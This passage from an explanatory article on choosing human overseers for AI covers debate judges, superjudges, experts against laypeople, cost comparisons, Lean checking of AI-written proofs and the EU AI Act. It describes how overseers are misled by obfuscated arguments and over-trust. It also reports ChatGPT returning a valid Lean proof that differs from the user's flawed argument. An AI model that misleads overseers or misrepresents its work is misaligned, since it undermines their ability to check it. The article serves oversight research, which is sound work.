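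The formula works because a correct answer is never the rejected option. If the AI is right 70% of the time, it chooses one of the three wrong options in the other 30%. The rejected option is equally likely to be any of those three, so it matches the AI's choice in a third of those cases, or 10% of all cases. That leaves the 90% in the example.

The formula requires specialists to be assigned to cases at random. If a receptionist sent every patient with chest pain to the cardiologist, the cardiologist would tend to reject the most plausible wrong answer, which is also the mistake the AI is most likely to make. The rejected answer would then match the AI's mistake more than a third of the time, and the formula would underestimate the AI's accuracy.

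A rejection also gives less information than a full answer. In this example, the estimate from the 300 rejections has a standard error of about five percentage points. Only 78 full answers would give the same precision. The "yes" answers allow an ordinary calculation of accuracy on another 100 questions. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. Here, that would reduce the standard error to about 3.4 points.

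The method becomes much less efficient as the number of options grows. If there are 16 options and the AI is right 20% of the time, matching the precision of one full answer takes 71 rejections. Specialists' mistakes also matter more. An error of one percentage point in q changes the estimate by three points with four options and by 15 points with 16 options.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on existing sets of questions. GPT-5-nano got 92.7% of a set of medical exam questions right according to the full answer key, and estimates from 300 rejections also averaged 92.7% over three runs. The method did much worse at assigning Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries. The estimate from rejections was 11%, with a standard error of about 16 points, compared with 19% from full answers.

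Some practical problems can be divided between specialists. Yin and colleagues suggest that when a large piece of software fails, the engineers responsible for each component could confirm that the fault isn't in theirs. An open-ended task, such as assessing an essay, may have no list of options to divide. Fields can also overlap, so a cardiologist and a lung specialist might both claim a case of breathlessness or both reject it. The experiments couldn't show how often this happens, because Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' verdicts from the answer keys instead of asking real specialists.

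## Who should be chosen as an overseer?

The best overseer depends on what the person has to check. A domain expert is probably the safest choice when the answer requires specialist knowledge, but a careful layperson may do about as well when someone can explain the evidence plainly. None of the debate experiments described so far gave the same debates to both experts and laypeople, so this advice rests on indirect evidence. In parts of mathematics, even the best experts can no longer check an AI's work by reading it, and software now does most of the checking.

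### Superforecasters and superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose to find, train or assemble "superjudges", modelled on Tetlock's superforecasters. Those forecasters owed their accuracy to particular methods and habits of thought, improved with careful practice, and did better still in teams. Brief training in probability helped even ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still there one to two years later.

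Judging an AI is harder than forecasting in two respects. First, an election forecaster learns the result within days, whereas an overseer may never learn whether a diagnosis was right. Second, an election doesn't adapt to its forecasters the way debaters adapt to their judge, so a judge with an excellent record may have weaknesses that no debater has found yet.

### Can we recognise a good judge without an answer key?

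Irving and Askell suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of known experts. These comparisons are substitutes for checking verdicts against known answers, and each needs testing on questions that do have known answers. For example, researchers could rank judges by how often they agree with their colleagues, then check whether the highest-ranked judges were right most often. If so, researchers could use the same ranking for questions whose answers nobody knows.

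Khan and colleagues selected their judges partly by agreement, but their published averages don't cover the second step. The evidence for using reasoning tests to choose overseers is weak. Test scores were only slightly linked to accuracy in *Confirmation Bias*, and obfuscated arguments could still mislead the judges Barnes and Christiano had screened.

Finding superjudges takes a lot of testing even with an answer key. Suppose an organisation wants judges who are right 90% of the time, and most candidates are right 80% of the time. To pass 95% of the better judges and fail 95% of the others, it needs a test of about 130 debates with a pass mark of about 86%. At half an hour per debate, each candidate would spend 65 hours on the test.

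If superjudges are rare, a large share of those who pass the test would still be ordinary judges. If five of 50 candidates are right 90% of the time, nearly all five will pass, but so will about two of the other 45, making nearly a third of those who pass ordinary judges. A second test on new debates would remove most of them.

### Does the skill carry over, and can people learn it?

There is almost no evidence on whether judging skill carries over from one subject to another. Irving and Askell consider this carryover essential, because highly capable AI systems will raise questions and arguments that no judge has met before. To test it directly, researchers could have the same people judge debates about law, physics and medicine, then check whether the best judges in one subject were also among the best in the others.

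Expertise may carry over to nearby fields less well than experts expect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field. In the paper's example, an experienced software developer uses an AI agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. She knows enough about programming to feel confident, but may miss a mistake that any daily user of the language would notice.

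Most of the evidence on teaching people to judge comes from forecasting. Irving and Askell list methods that might work for debate, including practice, peer review, tournaments and argument mapping (diagramming how each claim supports the next). Khan and colleagues trained their judges but had no untrained group for comparison. In the 2022 sandwiching experiment, seeing the correct answer after every question raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

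An overseer can also lose skill on the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. For example, a radiologist who only approves an AI's readings of scans will gradually get worse at reading them herself. Mitchell and colleagues start from Bainbridge's observation and recommend rotating overseers, teaching them to recognise fatigue, and making sure they keep practising the underlying work. Their position paper takes much of its evidence from automation in other settings, so it doesn't show how fast an overseer of current AI systems would lose skill.

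Practice also costs money. If reviewers spend one day in five practising without AI, their organisation pays for five days to get four days of review, which raises the cost of each review by 25%.

### Four ways to fill the role

**Random laypeople** are cheap to hire and easy to find. They are also the right people to ask about public preferences, such as whether a museum's chatbot is too formal. Their main weakness is that they share gaps in knowledge. Adding more laypeople doesn't fill those gaps, and a model trained on their verdicts will learn to repeat the resulting errors.

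**People selected for judging skill** should avoid many of the errors that laypeople make in debates, since the most common ones in the New York experiment came from careless reading. They could also judge debates on different subjects if their skill carries over. They fail when they don't know information is missing, like the layperson who never thought to ask about the patient's heart valve.

**Domain experts** know which questions to ask and can often follow an argument in fewer steps. But they are scarce and may trust the AI too much. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that an AI agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time but can lead developers to miss errors.

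**Mixed panels** suit questions that cross several fields. Irving and Askell give the example of medical malpractice, which may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and note that some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. A panel fails when members who don't understand the decisive point outvote the one who does. In a malpractice case, it would be better to let the doctor decide the medical question and the lawyers decide what follows legally.

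An invented example shows how the costs compare. Suppose an organisation has to settle contract disputes. A layperson earns $20 an hour and takes 30 minutes per dispute. A selected judge earns $30 an hour and also takes 30 minutes. A lawyer earns $200 an hour but takes only ten minutes. To find the selected judges, the organisation pays 50 candidates $20 an hour to take the 65-hour test described above, which costs $65,000. The panel consists of one lawyer and two selected judges.

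| Overseer | Working time per dispute | Cost per dispute, 1,000 disputes | Cost per dispute, 10,000 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 30 minutes | $10 | $10 |
| Selected judge | 30 minutes | $80 | $21.50 |
| Lawyer | 10 minutes | $33 | $33 |
| Panel of three | 70 minutes | $128 | $70 |

The selected judge costs more than twice as much as the lawyer for 1,000 disputes, because the cost of the test is spread over so few cases, but is cheaper for 10,000. The lawyer works quickly, which partly offsets her high hourly rate. If she is right 90% of the time and the layperson 60%, the extra $23 per dispute prevents 0.3 wrong verdicts on average. She is worth hiring if a wrong verdict costs more than about $78.

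The table leaves out the time spent waiting for an expert. Ten thousand disputes would take one lawyer about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. An organisation could hire more lawyers to finish sooner, but if only a dozen people understand a branch of mathematics, higher pay won't quickly increase their number.

### How often experts agree

Experts make mistakes and disagree, so their judgments are an imperfect standard. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) had experienced professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupation, such as legal briefs or engineering designs, without knowing which ones an AI had made. Two experts who compared the same pieces agreed about 71% of the time, where chance alone would have produced 50%.

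That figure implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time, if one piece was always truly better and the experts were equally accurate and made independent errors. Under the same assumptions, the majority verdict of three would be right about 91% of the time. But some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, since one lawyer may prefer a short brief and another a thorough one. Experts who agree may also share a mistake.

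Even careful experts get answer keys wrong. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians. The revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Sandwiching experiments treat the experts' answers as the truth, so if a key is wrong on 10% of the questions, someone who answers everything correctly will score at most 90% and may appear worse than someone who repeats the experts' mistakes.

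### Should researchers test oversight with experts?

Expert overseers give better verdicts today, but using them may hide how well oversight will work once AI surpasses every expert. Suppose a chemist oversees a debate about a new solvent and correctly decides that it is unsafe. She may have learned this from the debate, or she may have recognised a dangerous group of atoms before the debaters mentioned it. In the second case, her success is weak evidence of how debate would work for a substance that no chemist understands. This is why sandwiching experiments use experts only to grade the results. *Confirmation Bias* supports the concern, since some earlier successes probably depended on what the evaluators already knew.

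There is also a good case for using the strongest judges available, as Irving and Askell aim to do in their search for superjudges. If debate works only when the judge is above some level of ability, a failure with laypeople doesn't show that it would fail with experts. An organisation deciding whether to approve a dangerous system would presumably ask the best people it could find, so researchers need to know how well those people judge. A stronger judge might also prevent some harm during training, because the model learns from every wrong verdict.

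A layperson facing today's AI may also be a poor stand-in for an expert facing a future one. A layperson who doesn't know what "consideration" means in contract law can learn it from a textbook, and people have spent centuries working out how to explain it. A future AI might rely on a concept that nobody has taught to a human. Experiments with laypeople could then make oversight look easier than it will be.

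Much of the disagreement comes down to whether oversight depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the AI or on the judge's own ability. Researchers could test this by having laypeople and experts judge the same debates, with debaters of several strengths. If only the gap matters, laypeople judging a weak AI should do about as well as experts judging a strong one, and we could learn a lot about future oversight from cheap experiments with laypeople. If experts do better at the same gap, those experiments would underestimate how well experts can oversee stronger AIs.

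Until someone runs such an experiment, it makes sense to use different people for different purposes. When a verdict will be used to train a model or decide whether to release a product, choosing a layperson over an available expert only adds errors. But success with experts isn't enough to show that a method will still work on more capable systems.

### Mathematics after the experts

In mathematics, some AI work has already gone beyond what experts can readily check. In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. By August it had changed its approach and provided a machine-checkable Lean proof for each result in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

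The table shows how long it took people to check four later releases and what they established.

| Release | Who checked it | Time | What they established |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, 8 September | Hansen and his team | 4 weeks | The Lean code doesn't match the written proof |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, 6 October | OpenAI and outside mathematicians | First 4 days | 3 withdrawn and 14 repaired, with many still unchecked |
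| OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, 26 October | Five physicists | 15 days | The Lean code addresses the right problem |
| Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, 20 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities | 1 day | The statement and the proof are correct |

The October release was the hardest for people to handle. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the advisory group of mathematicians it consulted had not endorsed the results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI had also repaired 14 manuscripts by 10 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls this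 normal for research at this level.

Only about 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. A busy expert can sensibly treat most strangers' proofs this way, but would also discard a correct proof that was badly written.

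### What is left for people to check

An expert can use Lean to confirm that a theorem is true before anyone understands the proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. His proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he released it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

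The checkers didn't have to read it all. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts in number theory and Lean had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
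3. The code proves that statement and not an easier one with the same name. Two independent tools compared the two statements and found them identical.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

Only the first check requires knowledge of number theory, and experts had done it before the proof appeared. Anyone who knows how to run the software can repeat the other three. Using several programs is like using several judges, except that separately written programs are less likely to share a mistake than people who have read the same misleading argument.

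Checking the statement can be much harder for other problems. OpenAI claims that its Yang–Mills result shows that the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces have a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked whether the roughly million-line Lean code corresponded to the problem. They accepted the result, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Their expertise was still necessary, because someone who didn't know the physics couldn't have told whether the code was about the right equations.

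Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements for the October manuscripts matched the original problems. The match would be fairly easy to confirm for one of the most important results, that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example, using the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that rewrites the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although the original expression equals 1. The user asked for the same argument in Lean, but ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation,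 (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepts that proof, but the user's proof is still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. In one place, the paper's estimate needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five, so the code proves a weaker result. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because ordinary mathematical writing is ambiguous. If they are right, no program can be guaranteed to translate every text faithfully, and people will sometimes have to decide what the author meant.

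Human acceptance also takes longer than machine checking. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute considers awarding its million-dollar prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication and at least two years have passed while mathematicians come to accept it.

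For mathematics of this kind, a good panel would include someone who knows the problem and someone who knows Lean, each responsible for a different check. Dividing the work this way is harder for a medical diagnosis or a business plan, because no program can confirm that every step is right.

### What European law requires

The law sometimes limits whom an organisation can choose as an overseer. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk AI system in their work, such as one that ranks job applicants, must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

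An amending law that took effect in July postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act requires overseers to have authority, which the experiments on judging leave out. A recruiter who sees that a system is rejecting good applicants can't protect them if only her manager is allowed to overrule it. Under the Act, overseers should also be able to interpret a system's output, override it and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules contain little about whether people can realistically do all this at every decision. The Act doesn't set a test of competence, so a deployer has to decide whether a law degree, a good record as a judge or a week's training is enough.
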